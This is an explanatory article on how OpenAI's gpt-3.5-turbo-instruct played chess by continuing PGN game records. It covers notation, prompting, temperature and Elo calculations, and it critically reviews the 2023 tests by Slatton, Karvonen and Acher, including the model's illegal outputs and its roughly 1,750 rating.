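# Language models playing chess by completing written game records

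## How can a language model play chess by continuing a written game?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Chess players write their games down as text, so a model can play chess without any chess software. A person gives it the record of an unfinished game, and the model continues the record with the next move. In September 2023 several people tried this with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had just released. It played at roughly the level of a good club player, while OpenAI's better-known chat models played far worse and often made illegal moves.

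Unlike a language model, an ordinary chess program, known as an engine, is programmed to store the board, generate the legal moves, look ahead through the possible replies and pick the move that comes out best.

### Next-token prediction

Language models process text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability P(xt | x1, ..., x(t−1)) for every possible next token xt. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. In training, the developer runs the model on a vast body of writing and adjusts its internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that came next.

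That objective does not include winning at chess. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) offers what he calls simplistic speculation about why the model can still play well. He suggests that most games people post online are of high quality, so predicting the next word usually means predicting a good move. He also found an exception in the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings the king out on the second move (1. e4 e5 2. Ke2). Black's sensible reply is to develop the pieces normally, but the model played 2... Ke7, an equally terrible move. Carlini guesses that this is because people who meet the Bongcloud in real games are usually joking too.

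### Base, completion and chat models

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in general text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions or hold a conversation. A chat model is tuned for conversation, and users interact with it through messages. A completion model is any model that users give raw text to continue, whether or not it is a base model.

gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is a completion model and it is also instruction-tuned. In July 2023 OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* introduced it as an "InstructGPT-style" model, after the company's earlier line of instruction-following models, and listed the new base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, separately. So the contrast in this episode is between a completion model and chat models. People sometimes describe it as "base" against "chat", which is only loosely right, since the model that played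 well had also gone through tuning.

A completion model takes one free-form string, the prompt, while a chat model takes a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. OpenAI notes in its developer documentation that each format can imitate the other, because a single user message can hold a whole prompt and a plain prompt can hold a written-out dialogue. But OpenAI's page for *gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct* lists the model as compatible only with the older completions interface, so a tester using it had to change models to use the chat interface.

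New experiments with the model are probably no longer possible. OpenAI scheduled its shutdown for 28 September 2026 in the *Deprecations* list, and by November had removed it from the upcoming retirements.

### One position in three forms

Take the position after each side has moved the pawn in front of its king two squares forward, with White to play. Here it is as an unfinished record in PGN (Portable Game Notation), under an invented header:

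```
[Event "Club Championship"]
[Site "Leeds ENG"]
[Date "2023.09.20"]
[Round "4"]
[White "Marsh, Helen"]
[Black "Okafor, David"]
[Result "1-0"]
[WhiteElo "2210"]
[BlackElo "2175"]

1. e4 e5 2.
```

The format comes from the *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994), which readers of the internet newsgroup rec.games.chess wrote so that chess programs could exchange games. Archived games must have seven header lines, from the event to the result, and can also include the players' ratings. The numbered moves follow, and a complete record ends with a marker that repeats the result: 1-0 if White won, 0-1 if Black won, 1/2-1/2 for a draw, or an asterisk if the game is unfinished or its result unknown.

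A tester who wants the model to play leaves that last marker off, but the header still gives a result, although the game is unfinished. Carlini's header recorded a draw between Garry Kasparov, rated 2900, and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2800. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Mathieu Acher (2023) collected several hundred games between OpenAI's models and chess engines. His standard prompt recorded a Carlsen win in a world championship match dated more than a year in the future. Such a prompt resembles the start of the record of a finished game between very strong players.

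The moves are written in standard algebraic notation (SAN). A move is written as the piece's letter followed by the square it goes to, so Nf3 means a knight moves to f3. Pawns have no letter. An "x" marks a capture, "+" a check and "#" checkmate. O-O is castling on the king's side and O-O-O on the queen's side. In exd8=Q, a pawn captures on d8 and becomes a queen.

SAN normally leaves out the square the piece came from. The 1994 standard gives the example of two white knights, on c3 and g1, that can both reach e2, so the player must write Nce2 or Nge2. But if a black bishop on b4 pins the c3 knight, so that moving it would expose the white king on e1, only the g1 knight can legally go to e2, and the correct notation is Ne2. To write a move correctly, a model may therefore have to account for a pin elsewhere on the board. A reader can reliably decode a SAN record only by replaying the game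 from its first move. The standard also bars illegal moves from the list of moves, though they may appear in comments, so archives that follow it consist of long runs of legal play.

FEN (Forsyth-Edwards Notation) describes the same position in one line:

```
rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq e6 0 2
```

The first field lists the board row by row from Black's side, with small letters for black pieces, capitals for white ones and digits for runs of empty squares. The "w" means that White is to move, and KQkq means that both players keep the right to castle on either side. The square e6 is the one Black's pawn has just skipped, which matters for the special capture called en passant. The 0 counts the single moves, by either player, since the last capture or pawn move, and the 2 is the move number. FEN shows where every piece stands, which readers have to work out from a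 PGN record, but it omits the moves that led there. This was a problem when Carlini wanted to test the model on tactical puzzles, which the chess server Lichess stores as FEN. He found the games that the puzzles came from and gave the model their full records.

The chat form splits the game across messages. In Acher's layout, a system message tells the model that it is a top grandmaster in a serious game and should give its moves in PGN notation. One user message then holds only "1. e4", the next holds only "1... e5", and the model's reply should be White's second move. Acher put both players' moves in user messages, so the model's own earlier moves were labeled as the user's. The notation is the same as before, but there is no header and the moves no longer form one continuous text.

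### The playing loop

A small program connects the model to its opponent. Starting from "1. e4 e5 2.", with the model as White, one turn goes like this:

1. The program writes the header and the moves so far. The text ends on a move number, so the natural continuation is a move by White.
2. It sends this text to the model and asks for a few tokens.
3. The model continues the record, perhaps with "Nf3 Nc6". The program keeps Nf3 and throws away the rest, which is only a prediction of Black's reply.
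4. The program checks Nf3 against its own copy of the board. Free chess libraries do this work; python-chess' *PGN parsing and writing* documentation, for example, describes a list of errors, such as illegal or ambiguous moves, that the library compiles as it reads a game.
5. The opposing engine receives the new position and answers, say with Nc6. The program adds both moves, the record now reads "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3.", and the loop returns to the second step.

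If the model plays Black, the program ends the text after White's move instead, so the model might continue "1. e4" with e5.

The model never receives the program's board and retains nothing between turns, so each request includes the header and the full list of moves. A numbered pair of moves takes roughly eight tokens, so even a 200-move game would fit within the model's 4,096-token limit. If the model produces an illegal move, the tester decides whether to count the game as lost, ask the model again or repair the output.

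The prompt should end "2." with no space after it, because the model's tokens usually include the space before a word. Carlini followed this rule, but it once caused an error. His opponent castled kingside, so the record ended in "O-O", and the model continued with "-O", which changed the opponent's move to queenside castling. Carlini had not realised that one valid move could be the beginning of another, and he added the space for that case only.

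Temperature controls how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token. At any higher temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T, rescales the results to add up to one, and draws at random. For example, if each move were a single token, the model might give Nf3 a probability of 70%, Bc4 20% and Nc3 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, 0.8 shifts them towards the most likely move, to about 77%, 16% and 7%, and 2 makes them more even, at about 52%, 28% and 20%. OpenAI's *Create completion* reference page gives a permitted range of 0 to 2 and a default of 1.

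All three of those moves are sound, so picking one at random does no harm here, but it can later in a game. If random picking produces a serious blunder on 2% of moves, a player who makes 40 moves per game will blunder at least once in more than half of games (1 − 0.98^40 is about 0.55). Acher used temperature 0 for most of his games and 0.8 for some.

The second setting is a limit on output length. The default is 16 tokens, and Acher allowed five or six. A SAN move runs from two to seven characters, and Nf3 takes about three tokens, so his limit leaves room for little more than one move. With chat models, it also cuts off explanations. Acher points out that users of the ChatGPT website cannot set the temperature or the limit, which makes casual reports of ChatGPT's chess hard to compare with games played through a program.

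### Elo ratings and the weakened engine

To turn a pile of finished games into a measure of strength, testers use the Elo rating, the number that chess federations give their players. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. For a player rated 1,800 against one rated 1,700, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25, 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, and E is 1/1.56, or about 0.64. Over 100 games that means 64 points, for instance from 54 wins, 20 draws and 26 losses. Equal players expect 0.5 each, and a lead of 400 points gives about 0.91.

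Testers use the opponent's rating Rb and the score s to solve the formula for the unknown rating: R = Rb + 400 × log10(s/(1 − s)). A player who scores 25% against opponents rated 2,000 has an estimated rating of about 1,809. Acher used the method of FIDE, the international chess federation, which takes the opponents' average rating and adds or subtracts an amount from a table according to the score. With the 100 games above, chance alone could move the estimate by about 60 points in either direction.

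A person rated 1,800 is a strong club player who would beat nearly all casual players but lose nearly every game to a grandmaster. Against an opponent rated 2,800, the formula gives an expected score of about 0.003 per game, or one point in about 300 games. Acher places a FIDE rating of 1,750 in the top 15% of Lichess players at blitz, a fast form of chess. He revised this from the top 30% after a reader pointed out that Lichess ratings tend to run higher than FIDE ratings. Lichess players like chess enough to play it online, so the model would rank higher among everyone who knows the rules.

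Most of the opponents in these tests were versions of Stockfish, a free engine whose full strength Acher puts above 3,500, beyond any human. At that level it would win every game, and the scores couldn't be used to estimate the model's rating. Stockfish has a Skill Level setting, from 0 to 20, that makes it sometimes choose inferior moves. A tester picks a few levels, looks up an estimated rating for each, plays a batch of games and applies the formula. Acher's levels ran from an estimated 1,300 to 2,000. He had also tried limiting the engine by target rating and by search depth, but found this easy to get wrong because the results depended heavily on his hardware and on what else the computer was doing.

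The estimates for the skill levels are approximate. They come from calibration on a particular version of the engine, and Acher let his copy search to a depth of 20 instead of the usual 15. Stockfish's developers caution that ratings from different pools of opponents are difficult to compare. In *elo ratings in stockfish*, a post on a computer-chess forum, Larry Kaufman says the engine's Elo settings come from CCRL, a rating list for engines, and that engine ratings overstate differences in strength compared with human ratings. A model that earns a rating of 1,800 against weakened Stockfish might therefore do better or worse in a club tournament than a human rated 1,800.

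## Why were language models thought unable to play, and what changed in September 2023?

### GPT-2 and its lost queen

Language models played chess by text prediction before ChatGPT existed. In December 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander asked Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, whether OpenAI's language model GPT-2 could learn the game from written records. Branwen passed the idea to a collaborator, Shawn Presser, who had a working chess-playing model within a week. Presser trained the finished GPT-2 further on chess games, a step known as fine-tuning. Acher puts the number of games at 3.5 million in *Debunking the Chessboard*.

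Alexander tells the story in Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020), which includes his own game against the model. He plays only once every couple of years, and he won in 26 moves. The game was close until move 13, when the model, playing Black, moved its queen to a5, where White's queen could take it without losing anything in return. One reader's likely explanation was that a black queen on a5 often gives check to a white king on e1, so the move appears in many ordinary games. In this game, Alexander had already castled and his queen was on e1.

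Branwen thought the training format made the task very hard. With only a list of moves, the model has to reconstruct the position from the start of the game every time it chooses a move, while even MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is given the current position. He suggested rewriting the games as pairs of a position and the move played there.

Later that year, in *The Chess Transformer*, Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020) fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 2.8 million PGN games. The model produced recognisable openings, such as the English and the Exchange Slav, but its play weakened as games went on, and about 10% of its moves were illegal. It had also learned something about headers, since the higher-rated player won 70.9% of the time when it wrote whole games with ratings included. Noever and colleagues did not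 establish a rating for the model itself.

They used ordinary chess software to filter out illegal moves in live play, and they describe Presser's program as having a filter too. Acher credits Presser's model with consistently legal moves even 30 moves into a game, but with a filter, that is weak evidence of what the model had learned. So by the end of 2020, the best evidence was that a model fine-tuned on millions of games could imitate an opening but would then start losing pieces. A chatbot with no special chess training seemed likely to play even worse.

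### The funny videos and the serious tests

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its chess was known mostly for being funny. One Reddit user had it play Stockfish and reported that pieces appeared out of nowhere and that it once proposed capturing its own king with a rook. Kotaku's *AI Enters Chess Battle, Cheats, Still Loses Badly* quotes the user's verdict that ChatGPT "doesn't know how to play". Levy Rozman, a popular chess streamer known as GothamChess, made a video about a game between ChatGPT and Stockfish. *Surprising* (Fischer, 2023) recommended the video to readers of the news site ChessBase.

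Rozman said the video had nearly two million views by the time he released a sequel, in which he played ChatGPT himself. GoTranscript's *AI Chess Showdown* has the sequel's full text. ChatGPT captured its own bishop by castling while the bishop was in the way, and a few moves later the bishop was back on the board. By the end White had five rooks. When Rozman gave a check that should have led to mate, ChatGPT rejected it as illegal, saying it would expose Rozman's own king.

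Rozman's game against ChatGPT is very funny, but it is poor evidence of what the model could do. Rozman let most of the illegal moves stand, chose some of his own moves to cause confusion, and once added an extra knight to the board. After the first illegal capture, the moves no longer formed a legal game for the model to continue. ChatGPT also wrote a comment with each move, and almost no archived game records look like that.

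Chat models did not look much better in more careful tests. In *Large Language Models on the Chessboard*, Kuo, Hsueh and Tsai (2023) ran 1,000 games between Stockfish and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a version of the chat model behind ChatGPT. They opened each game with a short instruction and then sent one move per message. If the model's move was illegal, they asked again, and they stopped the game after ten illegal attempts in a row. The model won no games, but this tells us little because Stockfish was choosing among its top three moves and would have beaten any club player too. The model's illegal moves are more informative. It made at least one illegal attempt on 26% of its moves, and the average game lasted only about 19 moves.

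Kuo and colleagues then tried to improve the model's play with new prompts, running 400 games for each. Asking the model not to make illegal moves changed almost nothing, even though it could recite the rules perfectly. Including a summary of the rules made games shorter. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the moves worse, and Stockfish's average lead at move 20 rose from the equivalent of about 2.5 pawns to between four and a little over five. With board descriptions, the lead was more than 7.5 pawns, and the share of moves with an illegal attempt rose to 47%. Repeating the full list of moves in every message lengthened the games to about 24 moves, but illegal attempts became slightly more common.

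Doubts that language models could play chess remained after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Acher had seen GPT-3 propose many illegal moves, and he posted failures by GPT-4 as well. That summer, GPT-4 lost to Chessman Elite, a chess computer from the 1990s, set to beginner level.

Then on 6 September Grant Slatton (2023) reported on Twitter that GPT-4 could not play chess. He had expected to build a bot rated about 1,000, a beginner's level, but had "totally failed". He had tried verbose prompts, descriptions of the board and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The bot still lost badly to an engine that searched only one move ahead. Slatton shared his code and notes, and his report was more persuasive than a comic video because he had wanted the bot to work. But he had mostly added explanation to the prompt, and Kuo and colleagues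 had just found that explanation made a chat model play worse.

### Better play from the same chatbots

Some people had been getting much better chess out of ChatGPT by having the game so far written out before each move. In early 2023, one player told ChatGPT to do this and also told it, falsely, that it could consult the chess engine Stockfish. Full games had been impossible when the player and ChatGPT exchanged only single moves, but with the new prompt ChatGPT played a 28-move game without an illegal move, though it lost.

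Another blogger used the default GPT-3.5 model on the ChatGPT website to play 19 half-hour games on Chess.com. The blogger told the model that it was a grandmaster who should win in as few moves as possible, and gave it the full sequence of moves each time. It won 11 games, lost 6 and drew 2, and finished with a rating of 1402. One game lasted 61 moves, all of them legal.

That rating already includes a penalty for breaking the rules, because the blogger treated any illegal move as a resignation. But the blogger also ruled one game a draw after the opponent had been away from the board for half of it. Readers objected that Chess.com uses the Glicko system, a relative of Elo, and that the post did not record which illegal moves the model had tried. One of them also suspected that the model scored well because it knew more opening theory than its opponents. With only 19 games, chance alone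 could shift the estimate by about 150 points either way. Even so, winning 11 of 19 games against people on a chess site is quite different from what Rozman's viewers saw.

*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2023, compared two ways of prompting GPT-3.5. When the tester chatted with it normally, the model could not find a legal move by move 8 of one game and move 14 of another. The second prompt again cast the model as a grandmaster, asked for a move without commentary and supplied the complete game record at every turn. With this prompt, the model checkmated the weakest Stockfish setting on Lichess in 22 moves. Against the next setting, it was ahead by two queens and a rook when it tried to capture its own queen on move 33. The tester estimated its rating at about 1,000 and found that its moves were consistently legal for the first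 20 or 30 moves.

The post goes further and concludes that ChatGPT had "fully internalized the rules of chess", which is hard to reconcile with ChatGPT capturing its own queen and, in a third game, moving a rook through its own pawn. It is more plausible that the model had what researchers call a latent ability, one that it has but does not show under the test or interface in use, and that an ordinary conversation had failed to bring it out.

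Reports on GPT-4 differed. The blogger with the 1402 rating saw many illegal moves in two games. The LessWrong tester remembered that GPT-4 had needed the special prompt a few months earlier, but now found that it could play legally for a long time without it. The tester also tried Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and neither could play legal chess with either prompt.

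On 11 August 2023 Boris Power, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote on Twitter that nothing had been published and that the Elo was "around 1800". Slatton took him to mean GPT-4. Power gave no games, prompt or opponents, so outsiders could not check the claim. It also contradicted nearly everything they had seen. The gap was large, since a player rated 1,800 should score about 99% against one rated 1,000.

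### 18 September 2023

In one reply to Slatton, a user called zswitten had advised him to drop the verbose prompting, the board descriptions and the chain of thought, and to "stay close to a pure list of moves". OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on Monday, 18 September, and late that evening Slatton posted a new result. He had given the model a PGN prompt styled as a grandmaster game, an idea he credited to zswitten, and had copied in Stockfish's moves by hand.

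The model easily beat level 4 of Stockfish on Lichess, which Slatton rated at 1,700, and lost respectably to level 5, which he rated at 2,000. It never attempted an illegal move. In one win it sacrificed material in the opening and later let its opponent promote a pawn (exchange it for a stronger piece on the last row), but still gave checkmate with a pawn and king. Slatton also noticed that after the model blundered, it could still predict how Stockfish would punish the mistake. He thought that even a little search, in which a program checks likely replies before choosing a move, might raise its rating above 2,000.

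Less than two weeks after writing that GPT-4 could not play chess, Slatton reversed his conclusion. He estimated the new model's rating at about 1,800 and wrote that he now believed Power's claim about GPT-4. He suggested that the failure he had seen earlier was limited to the chat models.

The figure of 1,800 was rough. The levels on Lichess are preset opponents, separate from Stockfish's own 0 to 20 skill scale, and their ratings were uncertain. The LessWrong post had put level 3 at about 1,050, with a warning that its numbers were very approximate. If Slatton was right about level 4, it would be rated 650 points above level 3, which is hard to believe. He also knew Power's estimate when he arrived at the same number, so the two estimates were not independent.

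It was much easier to confirm that the model could play at all. The user jordancurve soon beat level 4 with a PGN prompt and published the prompts and code. About three and a half hours after Slatton's post, another tester reported beating levels 4 and 5, using a header for a game between the grandmasters Viswanathan Anand and Veselin Topalov. The same tester then tried Fischer Random, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row, and the model suggested an illegal move on move 2.

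On 19 September Joel Eriksson shared code that played the model against Stockfish set to a nominal rating of 1,700. clevcode's *skynet-dev* contains a short script for such a match and links to ParrotChess, a website where anyone could play the model in a browser. The name plays on "stochastic parrots", a critics' term for language models that combine likely words without understanding them. One LessWrong reader lost three games in a row there. Another, who estimated their own rating in the 1900s, lost more blitz games than they won, but thought the model looked no better than the old chat models when they kept the position closed and avoided its favourite openings.

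By Friday of that week Carlini had connected the model to a public Lichess bot and released the source code. The model could beat Carlini, who describes himself as a very casual player, but lost to one of his coworkers. It played at least a few thousand moves without making an illegal one, while GPT-4 could not finish a game against him without making several.

One tester saw the model make an illegal move late in the middlegame, though in a later, less normal game it kept finding legal moves as the tester gave away pieces to create chaos. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about language models, found the reports hard to believe and asked about methods and sample sizes. Acher shared his concern because most of the posts described a few games with one model, one prompt and one opponent. Larger tests began almost immediately, including one of 150 games against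 Stockfish.

### Two changes at once

Slatton changed both the model and the prompt between his two reports. His failed bot used GPT-4, a chat model, with long explanations and descriptions of the board, while his successful one used gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, with little more than a game record. He reported no games that paired the new model with the old kind of prompt, or GPT-4 with the new kind, so his results could not show how much of the improvement came from each change.

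The prompt clearly mattered. The LessWrong tester kept the same model and changed the prompt, and GPT-3.5 went from failing by move 8 to winning a game. But the model seemed to matter too. The reader who had struggled against ParrotChess tried other models, including GPT-4, with broadly similar prompts, and none of them scored well. Carlini's experience with GPT-4 also suggests that the prompt was not enough, although he does not describe his prompt.

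A fully fair comparison of GPT-4 and the new model was not possible. OpenAI offered GPT-4 to the public only as a chat model, so users had to send the PGN record inside a message, and the model had been tuned to answer messages. Slatton blamed RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the kinds of answers that people rate highly. His guess was reasonable, but the new model was also instruction-tuned, so his description of it as a "pure completion model" was too simple. The two models also came from different generations and might have been trained on different amounts of chess.

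When someone asked how much chess the new model had been trained on, Slatton replied that nobody knew. OpenAI partly answered the question for GPT-4 that December, when it disclosed that the model's pretraining data had included PGN games by players rated 1,800 or higher (quoted in Willison, 2024).

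## How strong was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and how firm is the figure of 1,800?

Slatton's estimate of 1,800 came from a few games in which he copied in Stockfish's moves by hand. Adam Karvonen wrote code that had gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct play 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and he also put its rating at about 1,800. In a post that Slatton (2023) added to his thread, Karvonen reported that 99.7% of the model's roughly 8,000 moves were legal and that the longest game lasted 147 moves.

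These figures imply about 24 illegal moves. If each came in a different game, 13% of the 180 games would contain one, so 99.7% is less impressive than it looks. The games against GPT-4 add little to the estimate of strength because GPT-4 lost many of them by proposing illegal moves, as the LessWrong user Rauno notes in *Rauno's shortform*. In the 150 games against Stockfish, chance alone could shift the rating by about 55 points in either direction.

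### Acher's design

Marcus had asked about methods and sample sizes, and Acher tried to answer him in *Debunking the Chessboard*. He first listed what could vary between tests: the model, the temperature, the limit on output, the header, the model's colour, the opponent's strength, and whether the game opened with random moves. With only a few values for each, he counted 2,880 combinations, which would have required 28,800 games at ten games per combination.

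OpenAI charged by the token, which made long games expensive. Acher set a budget of $100 and tested only a sample of the combinations. Of the 878 games he collected, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played 573. Its rating comes from 439 ordinary games against Stockfish 16. In the other 134, either the opponent moved at random or the game began with random moves.

Acher also made the model play Black, and was surprised that nobody seemed to have tried it. He worried that the games would repeat, so he started writing code to force different openings, but Stockfish's own play varied enough, even in the first few moves.

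The average game lasted 50 moves and the median was 44. Acher found no sign that illegal moves became more common as a game went on, though a text predictor might be expected to make more of them as positions become rarer.

### From a score to a rating

In 369 of the 439 games, the model made only legal moves. It scored 142 points in those games. Acher calculated its rating twice, once from the legal games alone and once with the other 70 games counted as losses:

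- Legal games only: 142/369 = 38.5%
- All games: 142/439 = 32.3%

In FIDE's table, a score of 38% means subtracting 87 points from the opponents' average rating, and a score of 32% means subtracting 133. Acher's opponents averaged about 1,830, so the sums are:

- Legal games only: 1,830 − 87 = 1,743
- All games: 1,829 − 133 = 1,696

The averages differ by a point because they cover different sets of games. The Elo formula gives almost the same answers, about 1,750 and 1,700. FIDE's table follows a slightly different curve and rounds scores to whole percentages.

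Averaging the opponents' ratings introduces a small error. Suppose a player whose true rating is 1,750 plays a quarter of their games against opponents rated 1,300 and the rest against opponents rated 2,000. They should score about 38%. Using the average opponent rating of 1,825, that score gives a rating of about 1,737, which is about 13 points too low. This error is smaller than the effect of chance, which could move either of Acher's totals by about 35 points.

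He also split the games by colour and by temperature:

| Games against Stockfish | Legal games only | All games |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,743 | 1,696 |
| Model plays White | 1,725 | 1,715 |
| Model plays Black | 1,809 | 1,671 |
| Temperature 0 | 1,789 | 1,742 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 1,573 | 1,519 |

In the games without illegal outputs, the model seems to be 84 points stronger with Black, which would be odd because White moves first and usually has a slight advantage. When all games count, it is 44 points stronger with White. The order changes because 59 of the 70 illegal outputs came when the model was Black, mostly in positions it was losing. Leaving those games out removes many defeats and makes the model look stronger than it was. The 44-point gap could easily be chance, because the model played at most 172 of these games as Black.

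Temperature made a much bigger difference. The model's rating was 223 points lower at 0.8 than at 0, a gap too large to be chance, even though only about 100 games used the higher setting. The overall figure of 1,696 therefore mixes two quite different levels of play.

Acher considered temperature 0 the fairer setting and settled on a rating of 1,750, give or take 50, so 1,800 is the top of his range. Changing the names and ratings in the header had almost no effect on the result. The only figure above 1,800 in the table is for legal games with Black, where leaving out defeats distorts the result most.

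Acher thought his estimate agreed well with the informal ones, which he gave as 1,700 from Eriksson and 1,800 from Slatton and Power. But Eriksson's 1,700 was the level Stockfish was set to, and Power had apparently meant GPT-4, so there was less independent agreement than Acher suggested.

### The 70 illegal outputs

An illegal output spoiled 16% of the games, yet only 0.3% of the model's 23,066 moves were illegal, the same share that Karvonen had found. Both numbers can be true because a small risk on every move adds up over a game. With a 0.3% risk per move, the chance of at least one illegal output in 50 moves is

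1 − 0.997^50 ≈ 0.14

The result is close to the observed 16% but not exact, because games differ in length and the risk was much higher in lost positions.

Acher's list shows how few of the 70 outputs were attempts at an impossible move:

| Output | Games |
|---|---|
| `1-0`, the marker for a win by White | 49 |
| `1-`, probably the start of the same marker | 4 |
| A promotion without the new piece, such as `gxh8=` | 6 |
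| The start of a comment, such as `{This` | 5 |
| A move that the rules do not allow | 6 |

In 49 games the model output 1-0, which is how a game record ends when Black resigns. The model was Black in 48 of those games, so it was in effect resigning. Acher checked the 48 positions with Stockfish. White had a forced mate in 19 and a large advantage in 25, and four were unclear. In the other game the model was White and recorded its own victory.

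Acher thinks the marker was an accident of text completion, but that it reflected a very accurate judgement of the position. His headers may have contributed, because both of the headers he published gave the result as 1-0. A model playing Black was therefore completing the record of a game that White had already won. Strong players also tend to resign lost games long before checkmate, so 1-0 was a reasonable continuation for a text predictor.

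The unfinished promotions are harder to explain. Acher found that raising the limit of five or six tokens, which could have cut off the last letter, did not help much. The comments look like fragments of annotated games. One began with the name of the grandmaster Peter Leko, and another with the code that records a player's remaining time.

That leaves six moves that were truly illegal, or 1.4% of games. This is about one move in 3,800. But when Acher describes these mistakes, he counts eight:

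- In three cases, the model moved a pinned piece.
- In three, a piece jumped over another piece that was in its way.
- In one, a pawn captured a pawn of its own colour.
- In one, a pawn moved to f7, a square it could not reach. This happened after 174 moves, the length of the longest game.

The two extra mistakes probably come from his games with random openings, where the model also made two illegal moves. One was a queen capture on c6, the same kind of capture he uses as an example of a piece jumping over another. Even eight mistakes would amount to only 1.8% of games, so the mismatch hardly matters.

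In Acher's experiments, 41 of about 338 games at temperature 0 (12%) contained an illegal output, compared with 29 of about 101 (29%) at temperature 0.8. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large, so his conclusion that temperature had no significant effect on the model's ability to play legal moves is hard to accept. Some of the gap may be indirect, because a model that plays worse reaches more lost positions and so has more occasions to write 1-0 instead of a move.

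### Should testers repair the output?

Most of these errors would be easy to fix. A program could add a Q to every unfinished promotion, since players nearly always choose a queen. If the model wrote 1-0, the program could ask again, or it could request several continuations and use the first legal one. Acher did none of this for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, although he completed promotions automatically for GPT-4. He was unsure how much to correct: "Are we here to assess GPT or to assess a corrected GPT?"

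One argument for repair is that ordinary chess programs are also restricted to legal moves. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained chess networks at Google DeepMind and let them choose only from a list of legal moves. They note that this is standard practice, used by both Stockfish and AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier chess program. When they removed the list, one of their networks, trained to copy Stockfish's choices, picked a legal move in 99.5% of ordinary test positions. A general language model that plays 99.7% legal moves does well by comparison.

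However, each repair adds chess knowledge that the model did not supply. With enough retries, even a very poor player would finish every game. Acher was also considering uses outside chess, where there may be no simple program to recognise an error, let alone correct it. Chess has fixed rules and perhaps a huge number of recorded games, so he took the remaining illegal moves as a sign that the model had not fully worked out the rules.

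Much of this disagreement goes away if one separates playing strength from knowledge of the rules. A resignation breaks no rule, so it should not count as an illegal move, but it loses the game, so it should count as a loss in the rating. On this view, the rating from all games is the best measure of strength, and the number of truly illegal moves, six, is the best measure of rule-following.

Repairs could not have raised the rating by much. Acher could have fixed the six promotions and the five comments, and made the model play on in the four unclear positions and in the game it had awarded itself. If the model had then won all 16 games, it would have scored 158 out of 439, or 36%, and its rating would have risen from 1,696 to about 1,727. That is still below the 1,743 for legal games only, a figure that excludes more than 40 games the model was clearly losing.

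### What the opponents' ratings are worth

Acher's margin of 50 points does not really cover the biggest uncertainty, the strength of the weakened Stockfish. If every Stockfish level were 100 points weaker than he assumed, the model's rating would fall by the same amount.

Stockfish's settings have long been only loosely linked to outside ratings. nextchessmove's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019) reproduces a note by the Stockfish developer Joost VandeVondele, who anchored the engine's Elo setting to a single other engine, goldfish 1.13, rated about 2,000 on the CCRL list. He meant the scale mostly to be consistent with itself and called the anchoring "a bit weak". Acher's estimates for the skill levels were newer, but also tied to one version of Stockfish.

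The gaps between levels also depend on how much time the engine has per move. Karvonen had different levels play each other 5,000 times at a hundredth of a second per move. Level 2 scored about 81% against level 0, a gap of 250 to 300 points, while level 15 scored about 65% against level 9, a gap of roughly 100. At 120 seconds per move, both gaps are about 300 points. The stronger level always had White, which complicates the comparison but could not explain why one gap shrank so much more than the other. A rating table that is right for one time setting may therefore be wrong for another. Acher limited the engine by search depth, so it is unclear how well his table applied to his games.

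Even a perfect engine rating would not settle how the model compares with people. Kaufman reasoned that, because the scale of engine ratings is stretched, weaker human players should do worse than strong ones against a Stockfish level with their own rating. If that is right, a score against the lower levels would understate how well the model would do against people. But Kaufman had no results to report and was asking other players about their experience.

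Ruoss and colleagues connected gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to Lichess, sending it the whole game in PGN as Carlini had done. After 181 games, its blitz rating was 1,755. The model also solved 66.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles, where a solution counted only if every move was correct. AlphaZero's policy network, the part that suggests moves, solved 56.1% without search.

The rating of 1,755 is on a different scale from Acher's 1,750, so the close match is not good confirmation. More than 95% of the Lichess games were against other bots, and bots and people there mostly play within their own groups. The best of DeepMind's own networks was rated 2,299 against bots and 2,895 against people only. To explain this gap of almost 600 points, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that ratings in the two groups may not be comparable, that bots may punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that people resign lost games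 that a bot would play on. Resignations helped their network because it sometimes played aimlessly in winning positions, and there is no particular reason to think that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would benefit as much.

A later test, the public leaderboard chessbenchllm, rates the model lower, at 1,643 on the Lichess scale for slow games, with a 95% range of 1,545 to 1,741. The model won 56 games, drew 39 and lost 23, and 99.6% of its moves were legal at the first attempt. The leaderboard calibrates its ratings mainly through games against Maia engines, neural networks that imitate human players of a particular strength. Models get one retry after an illegal move and lose the game if they make a second. The leaderboard records one such loss by gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, in April 2026.

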